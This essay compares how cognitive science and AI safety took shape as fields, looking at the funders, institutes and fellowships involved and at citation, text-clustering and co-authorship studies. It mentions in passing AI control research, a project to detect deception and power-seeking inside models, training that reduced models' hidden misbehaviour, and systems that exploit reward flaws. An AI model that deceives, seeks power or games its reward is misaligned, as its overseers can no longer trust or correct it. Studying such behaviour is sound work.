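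Some of the disagreement is about measurement. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, objects to the way Núñez and colleagues grouped journals by citation. They used hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar journals first, then keeps joining the resulting groups until only one is left. The result is always a tree, so a journal that connects psychology, linguistics and computer science has to go on a single branch. It will probably be placed with psychology, because most of its contributors trained in that field and cite what they know.

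Schunn adds that the same diagrams also show an opposite trend. Between 2000 and 2014, *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition* (joined later by *Topics*) drew closer together and moved further from the traditional journals of cognitive psychology. This is a little like what happened early on in neuroscience, and the original verdict was reached without considering it.

Bender, who works on anthropology and cognition, thinks that citation counts miss her discipline in particular because anthropologists prefer to publish in books. In one article she cites from *Cognitive Science*, more than half of the 51 references were anthropological, but only two came from anthropology journals. She also searched the themed collections in *Topics* and found that 55 contributions, 12 per cent of the total, dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. However, two of the collections were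 explicitly about anthropology, and the journal's editors seek out work from outside the mainstream. Her figures are evidence that the field can make room for anthropologists when they are invited, but not that it does so otherwise. Bender accepts that the overall imbalance remains.

Richard Whitley's *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984) suggests why a shared question was not enough to make cognitive science a single field. Whitley compared sciences by how far researchers depend on one another for useful results and techniques, and for the reputations that bring jobs. Particle physicists depend on one another heavily because they need the same machines and the approval of the same few hundred people. Most cognitive scientists could make their careers in another discipline. A linguist could read a psychology paper with interest, but other linguists would decide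 whether she got a post. Anthropologists were in a similar position. Bender remarked that research on cognition lies well outside mainstream anthropology, so an anthropologist who specialised in it would be neglecting the people whose opinion counted.

The lack of departments fits this explanation. *From Cognitive Science to the Mind Sciences*, a philosopher's recent case for dropping the label, notes that almost no cognitive science departments exist, 47 years after the Sloan report. Schunn explains the variety among the existing programmes more kindly, saying that small groups specialise to compete for students and money. Both could be right. Sun and colleagues' model would not have predicted a merger either, because it joins two disciplines only when collaboration between them outweighs the division, and sharing an academic society does not guarantee that much collaboration.

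Cognitive science may be closer to one of Galison's trading zones than to a single discipline. *Image and Logic* (1997), his history of particle physics, describes theorists, experimenters and instrument builders who worked together for decades while disagreeing about what their results meant. Galison compares them to peoples who trade in a pidgin, a simplified common language, and keep their own languages at home. Gentner similarly describes cognitive science as a group of people with six languages and one problem. She expects each of them to learn a second or third language, but doubts that the six will ever merge. She thinks most good exchanges will involve only two or three disciplines.

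A trading zone depends on fields with different methods and ideas to exchange, so the fall in computer science submissions is more worrying than the lack of a common theory. Matthew Goldrick, a linguist, argues that recruiting from more disciplines would treat only a symptom of a deeper problem, which is too narrow a view of what counts as evidence about the mind. For example, Gentner complains that reviewers expect every paper to include an experiment on human subjects. A rule like that will drive out people who build simulations, even if the society's charter commits it to welcoming them.

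### Where a field came from and whether it is real

In *Becoming cognitive science*, Goldstone (2019) defends the field on different grounds from most of the others. He argues that it has a coherent subject, namely systems with goals, in which perception, memory, planning and communication tend to occur together. If he is right, the weakness of the departments doesn't count against the field, because a problem can be coherent even when the people who study it are scattered.

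Even if Ben-David and Collins were entirely right, and Wundt turned to psychology only because he couldn't get a chair in physiology, the reaction times he measured in Leipzig would be no less accurate. To find out whether psychology has problems of its own, one would ask whether philosophers without laboratories or physiologists without theories of the mind could have answered its questions just as well.

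An institutional origin is still some reason for caution, because the field's boundary may reflect the institution's history rather than a real difference between problems. Psychology's spread to America is weaker evidence against that explanation than it looks, because many of the American psychologists had studied with Wundt and so had not arrived at the field independently.

Failed mergers are just as hard to interpret. Linguists and psychologists may have stayed apart because their problems differ, or because linguistics departments hire linguists. We can't tell which from the history of cognitive science, since both were true at once. Neuroscience also had departmental barriers and largely overcame them, at least in its journals, so such barriers don't always keep fields apart. But this took about half a century, and its cell biologists and behavioural researchers still write mostly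 different papers.

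## How founders, funders and training programmes shaped the subfields

University departments helped keep linguists and psychologists apart within cognitive science. AI safety had no departments of its own, so its researchers were sorted into subfields mostly by a few institutes, one large donor, company research teams and, more recently, short training programmes.

### How an institution creates a subfield

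Founding an institute creates paid jobs for people to work on a question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it employed a few people to study how humanity might ruin its long-term future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute created similar jobs in agent foundations when it turned to mathematics in 2013. People in these jobs train assistants and review one another's work, and the next institute hires from among them.

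A funder can have a similar effect by publishing a list of areas it will support. If the list separates interpretability from evaluations, a researcher whose project belongs to both has to choose one, and her choice affects who reviews the proposal and whom she meets afterwards.

The kinds of argument that funders accept also shape the subfields. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. *What just happened?*, an essay on changes in the field's thinking, links the movement's rise to a change in how people defended research directions, which they began to justify by appealing fairly directly to consequences. That kind of justification is easier to give for testing models' knowledge of weapons than for trying to define an agent.

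Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest early donor. It also funded *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. This is not evidence that the donor chose the survey's headings, but a newcomer who uses the survey as a guide to the field is relying on a source that has the same funder as much of the research.

Companies sort researchers by hiring them into named teams. According to the same survey, OpenAI's Safety Systems group includes teams for interpretability, robustness and pretraining safety. A team can also keep its name while changing what it works on, as Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team did. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of models. It now works directly on problems it thinks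 matter for making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress with experiments.

Managers may have less control than this suggests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he very rarely gets to assign anybody to anything, because researchers work on what they want to.

### Twenty years of recorded events

The most detailed record of these institutions is a genealogy of AI safety that one person compiled by hand and posted in July 2026. It contains 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, involving 129 actors and 18 research directions. An event can be a founding, a paper, a grant or a public statement, and each has a source and a confidence rating. As a rough measure of attention to each direction, the author also counted arXiv preprints whose titles or abstracts matched keywords for it.

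The "foundations and strategy" group of directions includes agent foundations, forecasting and broad reasoning about humanity's future. Its share of events fell from 67 per cent in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent between 2024 and mid-2026. The share for technical safety, which includes interpretability and evaluations, rose to about 60 per cent.

The percentages exaggerate the change in foundations and strategy. It accounted for six of the nine events recorded in the first period (67 per cent) and about five of the 82 in the last, leaving out grants (6 per cent). Its count hardly changed, while the count for the rest of the field rose from three to about 77.

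Even this comparison is shaky, because event counts depend partly on how hard the author looked. The author used primary sources to cover recent years in far more detail than the early years, which rest on retrospectives. Every event recorded before 2013 is also the founding of an organisation, and a list without any early papers will make it seem that institutions came before ideas, whether or not they did.

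Other evidence supports the direction of the change. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that more than 80 per cent of full-time technical safety researchers do empirical work, though this is one author's guess. The people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, governance and black-box evaluations, which test a model without looking inside it. Overreliance on theoretical argument was among the most common themes when they discussed the movement's mistakes.

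### Where the grants went

The genealogy lists 79 grants worth $763.6 million, giving the amount, recipient and year of each. Open Philanthropy dominates the early ones. Its annual spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI. In 2019 it committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University.

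A second large donor, the FTX Future Fund, lasted less than a year. It was financed by a cryptocurrency exchange and pledged about $160 million in all when it launched in 2022. The named grants to AI safety that could be traced total $18.7 million. The exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients then had to give money back.

Government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as national AI safety institutes opened in several countries. Philanthropy is still ahead over the whole period, with about $415 million in itemised grants against $339 million from governments. About three-quarters of the government figure comes from four announced budgets (two British, one Canadian and one Australian), which can differ substantially from what researchers eventually receive.

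Evaluations gained the most from this change. The genealogy itemises no grants for them before 2024, but about $96.7 million in grants by the end of 2025.

| Source of evaluation funding | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Canadian AI safety institute | 36.5 |
| Australian AI safety institute | 19.7 |
| US AI safety institute | 10.0 |
| Schmidt Sciences (philanthropy) | 10.0 |
| EU AI Office | 9.8 |
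| AI Safety Fund (AI companies' joint fund) | 9.2 |
| Open Philanthropy | 1.5 |

Nearly four-fifths of this is government money, and the total depends heavily on how the author classified it. The Canadian and Australian institutes' budgets count entirely as evaluations, but the author put the British institute's initial £100 million under field-building, a category for training and infrastructure. Moving that budget to evaluations would more than double the evaluations total.

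The zero for evaluation funding before 2024 is also suspicious, because specialist evaluation groups already existed by then and had paid staff. The list of grants certainly has gaps, since it includes only $176.8 million from Open Philanthropy, whose published annual totals add up to about $304.5 million.

### Interpretability's missing money

Interpretability has only $1.04 million in itemised grants, but the number of papers matching its keywords rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. To compare directions, the author calculated

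gap = log₂ [P / (k·M)]

where P is the number of papers in a direction, M is its grant money, and k is the average number of papers per dollar across the field. A direction with exactly as many papers as its money would predict has a gap of zero. Interpretability has about 36.9 times as many, which gives a gap of 5.2, the largest in the dataset.

If k stays the same, interpretability would need about $38 million to reach the average. That is $37 million more than it has, which is not much for an AI company. The announcement from Google DeepMind's team has eight authors. If each cost the company $1 million a year, including computing (an invented but not absurd figure), their total cost would reach $37 million in less than five years. Anthropic and OpenAI have interpretability researchers too. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million in a single round. The author leaves this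 out of the grant totals because investors expect a return.

Some of the missing money may also be counted under other headings. Field-building, the largest category at $326.1 million, includes fellowships where many people learn interpretability. The genealogy's author could not assign another $83.6 million to any safety direction, and much of that is in general grants for technical safety.

But companies also pay for other kinds of safety research, so counting their spending would raise the average for the whole field. The gap would close only if interpretability depended on companies more than most directions do. It probably does, since companies can give researchers access to the internals of their best models, but nobody has published the accounts that would show whether this is true. I can't put a percentage on it from these figures, but company spending could plausibly explain most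 of the gap, and perhaps all of it.

The growth in papers is less unusual than it looks. The author also ran a combined search for safety papers that counted each paper once:

| Papers matching keywords | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| Learning from human preferences | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 |
| All AI safety, without duplicates | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |

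Interpretability research grew about 9.5-fold in four years, while safety research as a whole grew nearly 11-fold. Interpretability roughly kept pace with the field despite having little grant money designated for it.

### Reward modelling and the part that left

Learning from human preferences grew 71-fold over the same years, and the genealogy lists no itemised grants for it. This research began as a safety topic. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described systems that exploit flaws in the reward they are trained to maximise, and tasks whose results people lack the resources to check often. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues published a method that doesn't require anyone to write down a reward.

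A person looks at two attempts at a task, A and B, and says which is better. After many such comparisons, researchers train a second model, the reward model, to give each attempt a score r that predicts people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The researchers then train the original system to produce attempts that score highly.

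When researchers applied this method to language models, it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and companies made it a standard part of training. Some of the growth in papers reflects new vocabulary, because the search also covers later methods that learn from the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Engineers who do this work today usually call it product development, though it would have counted as safety research in 2017.

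By the transfer test, no real boundary separated this method from ordinary machine learning, because it remained just as useful when people with no interest in safety adopted it. But the method works best when people can tell which of two answers is better. Supervising a system whose work people cannot judge is a harder problem, and it stayed within AI safety, where it is called scalable oversight.

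Companies' own publications support this reading. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) classifies 39 per cent of the relevant public papers from leading AI companies as enhancing human feedback, which it defines as finding better ways to use human preferences in training when people might struggle to give adequate feedback. So several years after companies adopted the basic method, they were still publishing a great deal of safety research on the cases it handles badly.

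So a part of AI safety left the field once it was solved, or at least worked well enough to sell. This is better evidence about the field's outer boundary than about its internal divisions. Researchers tend to stop calling a topic safety once companies have commercial reasons to work on it, so the boundary depends partly on what is profitable. Probes or automated tests could leave in the same way if they became routine engineering. Once a method no longer counts as a safety topic, it may be nobody's job to track where it fails.

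### How fellowships sort newcomers

Many people now enter AI safety through fellowships, which typically pair a junior researcher with a mentor for a few months. The best-known research fellowships accept fewer than 5 per cent of applicants, so the people who choose mentors and projects strongly influence which subjects attract new researchers. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS, one of the largest fellowships, planned to set up an advisory board for choosing mentors.

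A researcher's first placement can have lasting effects, which is how path dependence would work for an individual. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2024 fellowship describes a fellow with a mathematical background who moved into developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a model during training. PIBBSS thinks this might not have happened without the fellowship. MATS tells applicants to its *Summer 2026* programme that scholars in its largest combined stream frequently receive funding and further mentorship afterwards.

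In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg treated fellowship projects as bets on where the next researchers should go. Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with research themes.

An advantage of this method is that it uses mentors' actual offers instead of their opinions about the field. But it counts projects rather than people, and is weak evidence of what applicants would have chosen for themselves. The result also depends on how mixed projects are counted. For example, the combined stream at MATS covers AI control, scalable oversight, model internals, model welfare and security, among other things, and could count as one entry or several.

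Projects that combine subfields are easy to find. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, and one from Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at Berkeley has three labels: alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. It aims to find signs of deception and power-seeking inside a model, then use them to stop a harmful action before the model takes it. The mentors in Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* include a legal scholar, Noam Kolt, who offers a project on legal safety evaluations. If the divisions between subfields followed sharp differences between problems, fewer mentors would probably design projects that cross them.

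The line between technical and governance work looks firmer. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes into three columns, for technical research, policy and governance, and generalist work. It has no separate column for interpretability, evaluations or agent foundations. The author calls the placements "somewhat vibes based", but people's careers show a similar pattern.

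Another analyst examined 647 public profiles of people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships, and found that 139 (21.5 per cent) had done more than one. The strongest links from MATS, which is mostly technical, were to SPAR (13 people), AI Safety Camp (9) and ARENA (7), a technical training course. GovAI, a governance institute, had equally strong links with ERA (13), IAPS (9) and the Talos Network (7). ERA has both technical and governance tracks, while the other two do policy work.

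MATS and GovAI had the most profiles in the data, with 218 and 118. If people moved between programmes at random, the link between these two should be the strongest. It is not among the top ten, even though the tenth-strongest link has only four people.

The profiles probably cover between a third and a half of all alumni, because they include only people who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. The pattern may exist because policy work needs different skills, or because GovAI's selectors recognise the names of other governance fellowships. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) is slight evidence against a simple difference in skills. The programme's fellows came from a variety of professions and academic disciplines, and some took on projects in subjects entirely new to them.

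Fellowships in turn depend on funders. AI Safety Camp's organisers once appealed for support under the title *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, and a former participant replied that closing a programme with an excellent five-year record would be a terrible idea. The camp survived and was one of the four programmes in Garg's analysis.

### Whether money came first

AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to work against its users, best supports the view that funding creates subfields. Redwood Research, the group most associated with it, started in June 2021. Over the next three years it received $25.4 million from Open Philanthropy and $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund. It had a formal research agenda on control by 2023, and papers on control became common only later. By then Redwood had received more than four-fifths of the $32 million. The donors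 seem to have backed a group of people who later settled on a subject.

Governance also had money early. Its itemised grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, well ahead of its papers on arXiv. But policy researchers often write briefings for officials, which never appear on arXiv, so the comparison understates their output. Agent foundations also had more money than one would expect from its papers but still faded, so grants evidently cannot keep a subfield growing by themselves.

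Interpretability and learning from human preferences both grew with little or no grant money under their own names, which is evidence against the claim that a subfield needs dedicated grants. But companies paid for much of the work, for reasons a charity wouldn't have. It would be more accurate to claim only that a subfield needs somebody to pay for it, but that is true of nearly all research and doesn't explain where the boundaries between subfields fall.

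Closures offer a more direct test. If an institution created a subfield and was all that held it together, work in that subfield should shrink when the institution closes. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, which became the main institutional home of scalable oversight, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, and did not set up a named successor.

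OpenAI continued related work. In December 2024 it published deliberative alignment, a method that trains models to reason about safety rules before they answer. In September 2025 it worked with the evaluation group Apollo Research on training that reduced models' hidden misbehaviour about 30-fold but didn't eliminate it. These projects share some of Superalignment's aims but don't replace its programme, so research on the problem seems to have continued more than the team's particular approach did.

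The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in April 2024, after nineteen years. Its closure is a weaker test because other institutes, including one that opened in Cambridge in 2013, were already studying global risks, and interest in such broad strategic research had already been falling for years.

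## What texts, citations and co-authorship show about the field's divisions

Computers can count the words researchers use, the papers they cite and the colleagues they write with. These counts record what researchers themselves did, whereas grants and closures record what institutions did. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) made an early count of this kind in *AI safety* and found a significant increase in research activity since 2015 and a severe lack of work on concrete policies.

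Some counts of papers cannot show whether the subfields are real, because researchers chose the categories before counting. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a language model to sort papers into eight predefined categories, including interpretability and governance. The counts can show how big each category is, but not whether someone sorting the papers without those definitions would have arrived at the same eight.

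### Five clusters of text

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) used an algorithm to find groups among 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated website where researchers share informal work, and 707 papers from arXiv. A language model, SPECTER, turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for similar texts. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the researchers used the opening paragraphs instead.

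They then applied a method called k-means. The researcher chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the texts. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

S = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers for text i, and c(i) is the centre of its group. Adding groups can reduce the sum, which would reach zero if every text had its own group, so researchers look for the point where another group no longer reduces it much. Kirchner and colleagues chose five groups and acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective. They named the groups themselves after looking at the most prolific authors and the most common words in each.

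| Cluster | Texts | Most prolific authors (texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154), Scott Garrabrant (95) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Stuart Armstrong (54), Steven Byrnes (32) |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20), Dan Hendrycks (17) |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Sergey Levine (55), Pieter Abbeel (34) |
| AI governance | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21), Allan Dafoe (19) |

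Of today's four subfields, governance has its own cluster, and agent foundations is close to the cluster called alignment foundations. Interpretability and evaluations have no cluster of their own. Most interpretability papers probably went into the tool alignment cluster, which covers systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.

The absence of separate clusters for interpretability and evaluations is weak evidence that these categories are artificial. Both were small in early 2022, and a sixth or seventh cluster might have matched one of them. The two clusters that did appear are better evidence that some divisions are real, because nobody specified them in advance.

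However, some of the separation the algorithm found may reflect writing style rather than subject matter. Theoretical work, including foundations and governance, appeared mostly on the forum, while applied work appeared mostly on arXiv, and the opening of a forum post reads quite differently from an abstract.

Five people also wrote up to 45 per cent of the foundations cluster (444 of its 988 texts, or slightly fewer if they wrote some together). Two of them, Garrabrant and Abram Demski, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and colleagues tend to share a vocabulary. But Armstrong is among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters, so the algorithm wasn't simply sorting texts by author.

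SPECTER's developers trained it partly on citations, so papers that cite one another get similar lists of numbers. The clusters may therefore reflect who cites whom as well as what the texts are about.

The cluster sizes don't match the number of texts either. They total 3,201, but the two sources contain only 2,845 texts, and Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the extra 356. They collected forum posts in March 2022 for the analysis and again in June for the published dataset, but the March collection should be smaller, so the dates don't explain the surplus. None of the other sources in their dataset has 356 items. The extra texts are 11 per cent of those clustered, and they could considerably affect governance, the smallest cluster, if many of them ended up there.

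As a check, Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier to find more alignment papers on arXiv and added these to the map, and the cluster structure persisted. This makes it less likely that the five clusters depend on which papers they first collected, but it doesn't test the choice of five clusters or of k-means.

### Clusters of citations

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) started from citations. Toner and Acharya worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which was founded with funding from Open Philanthropy. The center's Map of Science groups papers from every discipline by which papers cite one another.

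They searched the map for three kinds of research: interpretability, robustness (preventing failures under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) and reward learning (having a system learn what people want instead of giving it a fixed objective). They used keywords to find 42 candidate clusters and cut these to 13 by reading titles. They then read a random sample of papers from each and kept the eight clusters where at least 40 per cent of the papers seemed relevant.

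| Area | Clusters | Papers | Subject of the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | Inputs designed to make a system fail |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | Making neural networks easier to understand |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | Robots that learn from people |

The three areas came from a DeepMind blog post and a list of topics for an Open Philanthropy fellowship, so the search began with divisions drawn by a company and a funder. But if interpretability and robustness researchers had cited one another freely, their papers would have been in the same clusters. The papers were mostly in separate clusters, which is modest evidence that the labels matched what researchers read.

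The study is less informative about the other subfields. Toner and Acharya left out legal and political research and had no category for evaluations. The closest match is a cluster of 781 papers on testing and verifying machine learning systems, which they put under robustness.

They found that reward learning fits awkwardly within AI safety. Its clusters belonged to research on human-robot interaction, and much of the work seemed to have other motives, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Their estimates for this area are also shaky. For one cluster, the main text gives 81 per cent of papers as relevant, while the appendix gives 56 per cent.

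They also found, without looking for it, a cluster of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI. Its most-cited work was Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, followed by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that tried to turn philosophical worries into technical problems. *Concrete Problems* was grouped with books by Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom and the roboticist Hans Moravec, rather than with the research on robustness or reward learning, where one might have expected it. This suggests that people who wrote about AI safety as a subject and people who worked on its technical problems still largely read different work at that time.

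A major update to the map in August 2021, before the study came out, replaced each of the eight clusters with a fairly similar one. The brief also doesn't report how often papers in one cluster cited papers in another, so it shows that the clusters were separated but not how strongly.

### Two hundred papers and their authors

In 2026 a group of social science doctoral students used co-authorship instead, partly because citations are often ambiguous, whereas co-authors have clearly worked together. They picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, starting with landmark papers and checking their choices against four expert reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and more than 95 per cent of the authors belong to a single connected network.

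That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the papers have at least nine authors each on average and every paper connects all of its authors. One person who signs two papers with long author lists can connect dozens of others. A collection of papers that experts recommend is also likely to repeat the same names.

The students gave each link a weight of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors on the paper, to keep papers with long author lists from dominating the network. A link from a two-author paper gets a weight of 1, and a link from a 101-author paper gets 0.1. But each person on the longer paper has 100 links from it, with a total weight of 10, so long papers still count heavily.

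The students conclude that people with several affiliations hold the network together. They measured this by betweenness, which is how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Fewer than 10 per cent of authors had several affiliations across the papers, but these authors made up more than 60 per cent of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness.

Much of this result may follow automatically from the number of papers each person has. Someone with only one paper in the collection has a betweenness of zero, because their co-authors are all directly linked to one another. They have also had little chance to change affiliation between papers. People with several papers are therefore more likely to have both a high betweenness and several affiliations.

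This effect appears to be large, judging by the students' own numbers. A quarter of 1,815 authors is about 454, and 60 per cent of those would be 272 people, but at most 181 people have several affiliations. The figures are compatible only if far fewer than a quarter of the authors are above the threshold, presumably because so many are tied at zero. A fairer test would compare authors with the same number of papers.

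The network compares sectors, such as universities and companies, not subfields. Institutions showed almost no preference for partners of their own type, scoring 0.087 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means they work only with their own type. The students liken the field to a trading zone, which seems a fair description of how its sectors work together. The low score also makes it less likely that the subfields are separate simply because companies and universities are. To find out whether interpretability researchers write papers with governance researchers, someone would have to label the network's 1,815 authors by subfield.

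### The divide between safety and ethics

Researchers have measured the division between AI safety and AI ethics in much more detail. AI ethics is the study of harms such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and systems that nobody is accountable for. This division is the outer boundary of AI safety, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini thought people had drawn in the wrong place.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

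They scored each paper by the share of its keywords that were safety keywords. A paper with only safety keywords scores 1 and counts as pure safety, a paper with only ethics keywords scores 0 and counts as pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. They scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers. Then they linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

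They report a homophily of 83.1 per cent, so about five links in six join members of the same group. According to their abstract, just 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of connections between the groups. They conclude that the two communities are deeply insular and that only a handful of people connect them.

The keywords make this hard to interpret. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are ethics keywords, while "interpretability" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) are safety keywords. "Transparency" counts as ethics, but "AI transparency" counts as safety. A paper on regulating models that might escape human control could easily be classified as mixed, or even as pure ethics. So a gap between governance researchers and technical researchers would show up here as a gap between ethics and safety.

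The mixed group is also much larger than a reader would expect from the headline. In this table, the figures for single-paper authors are the total minus the repeat authors.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors of one paper | 52.1% | 38.8% | 9.1% |
| Authors of two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

The network includes only the 4,564 authors in the bottom row, and just over half of them are mixed. That is surprising for two communities that are said to keep apart. But a single ethics keyword in one paper is enough to make a safety researcher mixed, so the figure doesn't mean that half of these people work equally on both subjects. If each person wrote two papers on randomly chosen subjects, about 59 per cent would be mixed, and with three papers about 81 per cent would be. The real figure is lower than either, so researchers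 do specialise, though many have at least one paper that touches on the other subject.

### Why the overall figure is higher than both groups' own

Roytburg and Miller also report homophily for each group, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the groups is counted once in the overall total but in both groups' own totals.

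Suppose there are 277 links between safety researchers, 214 between ethics researchers and 100 between the groups. The three figures are then

- safety: 277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5%
- ethics: 214 / (214 + 100) = 68.2%
- overall: (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

These match the published figures exactly. The same arithmetic also works for a second network, which links papers that share an author. Homophily in that network is 46.5 per cent for safety, 61.6 per cent for ethics and 71.2 per cent overall.

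The match exposes a problem with the author labels. The paper defines pure safety and pure ethics authors as people who have written only pure papers of that kind, so no one in one group could have written a paper with someone in the other, and the network could have no direct links between them. Roytburg and Miller must have used looser labels for the network, perhaps assigning each author to whichever side scored higher. If so, their statement that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one side cannot be right. The code they released with the 2026 conference version should show which labels they used.

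Some of the homophily also comes from the scoring method, because a shared paper moves both authors' scores in the same direction. For example, everyone might write three papers, each assigned to safety or ethics by a coin toss, and get the label of the majority. Two people who had written one paper together would then have the same label 62.5 per cent of the time instead of 50, even if neither cared which side the other was on.

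Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, which removes this effect from the shuffled baseline but not from the observed figure. A fairer test would shuffle the labels among papers and then recompute each author's label.

Modularity measures the divide better because it subtracts the homophily expected by chance. In the example above, safety researchers account for 55 per cent of link ends and ethics researchers for 45 per cent. If links formed at random, about 51 per cent would fall within a group. Modularity is therefore 0.83 minus 0.51, or about 0.33 when calculated from unrounded figures. For the network of papers it is only about 0.19. The divide is moderate among authors and fairly weak among their papers, and the built-in effect probably inflates the figure for authors.

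### A handful of bridges

The claim about 5 per cent of papers does not match the results either, because the relevant table counts authors. The 5 per cent of authors with the most links are on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups. But after Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the same share of authors was on 86.4 per cent of the paths. Almost any way of splitting this network in two would make the same few people seem to connect the groups, because they have written with so many others.

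Roytburg and Miller call the connections between safety and ethics research extremely fragile because the share of paths through the top authors falls quickly as they remove the best-connected people. But the share also falls in the shuffled networks. After 200 authors are removed, the top 5 per cent are on 50.8 per cent of the paths in the real network and 47.5 per cent in the shuffled one. This difference is too small to support a claim about safety and ethics in particular.

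Of the pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent are within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were assigned at random. The figure is 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety researchers, but only 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. This could be because ethics researchers work in many small groups, while more of the safety researchers belong to one large network.

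### How many of the safety papers are about safety

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 conference papers to find out whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people. It defined safety research narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. This definition follows the frameworks AI companies use to decide which risks require action.

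Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled in their own data and compared the two sets of labels. The labels agreed for 81.1 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but for only 27.3 per cent of those they had called safety. Silva and Oduro classed another 31.0 per cent of the safety papers as work on the reliability of ordinary systems, and 32.1 per cent as general machine learning. They don't treat this as an error, since older research agendas count robustness as safety. But much of the divide between "safety" and "ethics" may therefore be a divide between ethics and mainstream machine learning.

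The two literatures do look different under the narrower definition. Only 11.3 per cent of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 per cent of ethics abstracts. About 1 per cent of safety papers study human participants, while about 10 per cent of ethics papers do. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, which class most work on social bias in language models as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, so they also recorded each paper's vocabulary regardless of its category. Only 3 of 254 papers about race described racial harm in the language of safety.

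Several of those papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave better, disadvantage speakers of African American English. A safety measure had caused the harm, but the researchers presented their work as ethics. An engineer repairing such a filter would have to deal with both the toxic language it should catch and the harmless text it wrongly removes. At least in this case, the boundary seems to follow the researchers' vocabulary rather than a difference between problems.

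### What the two sides study

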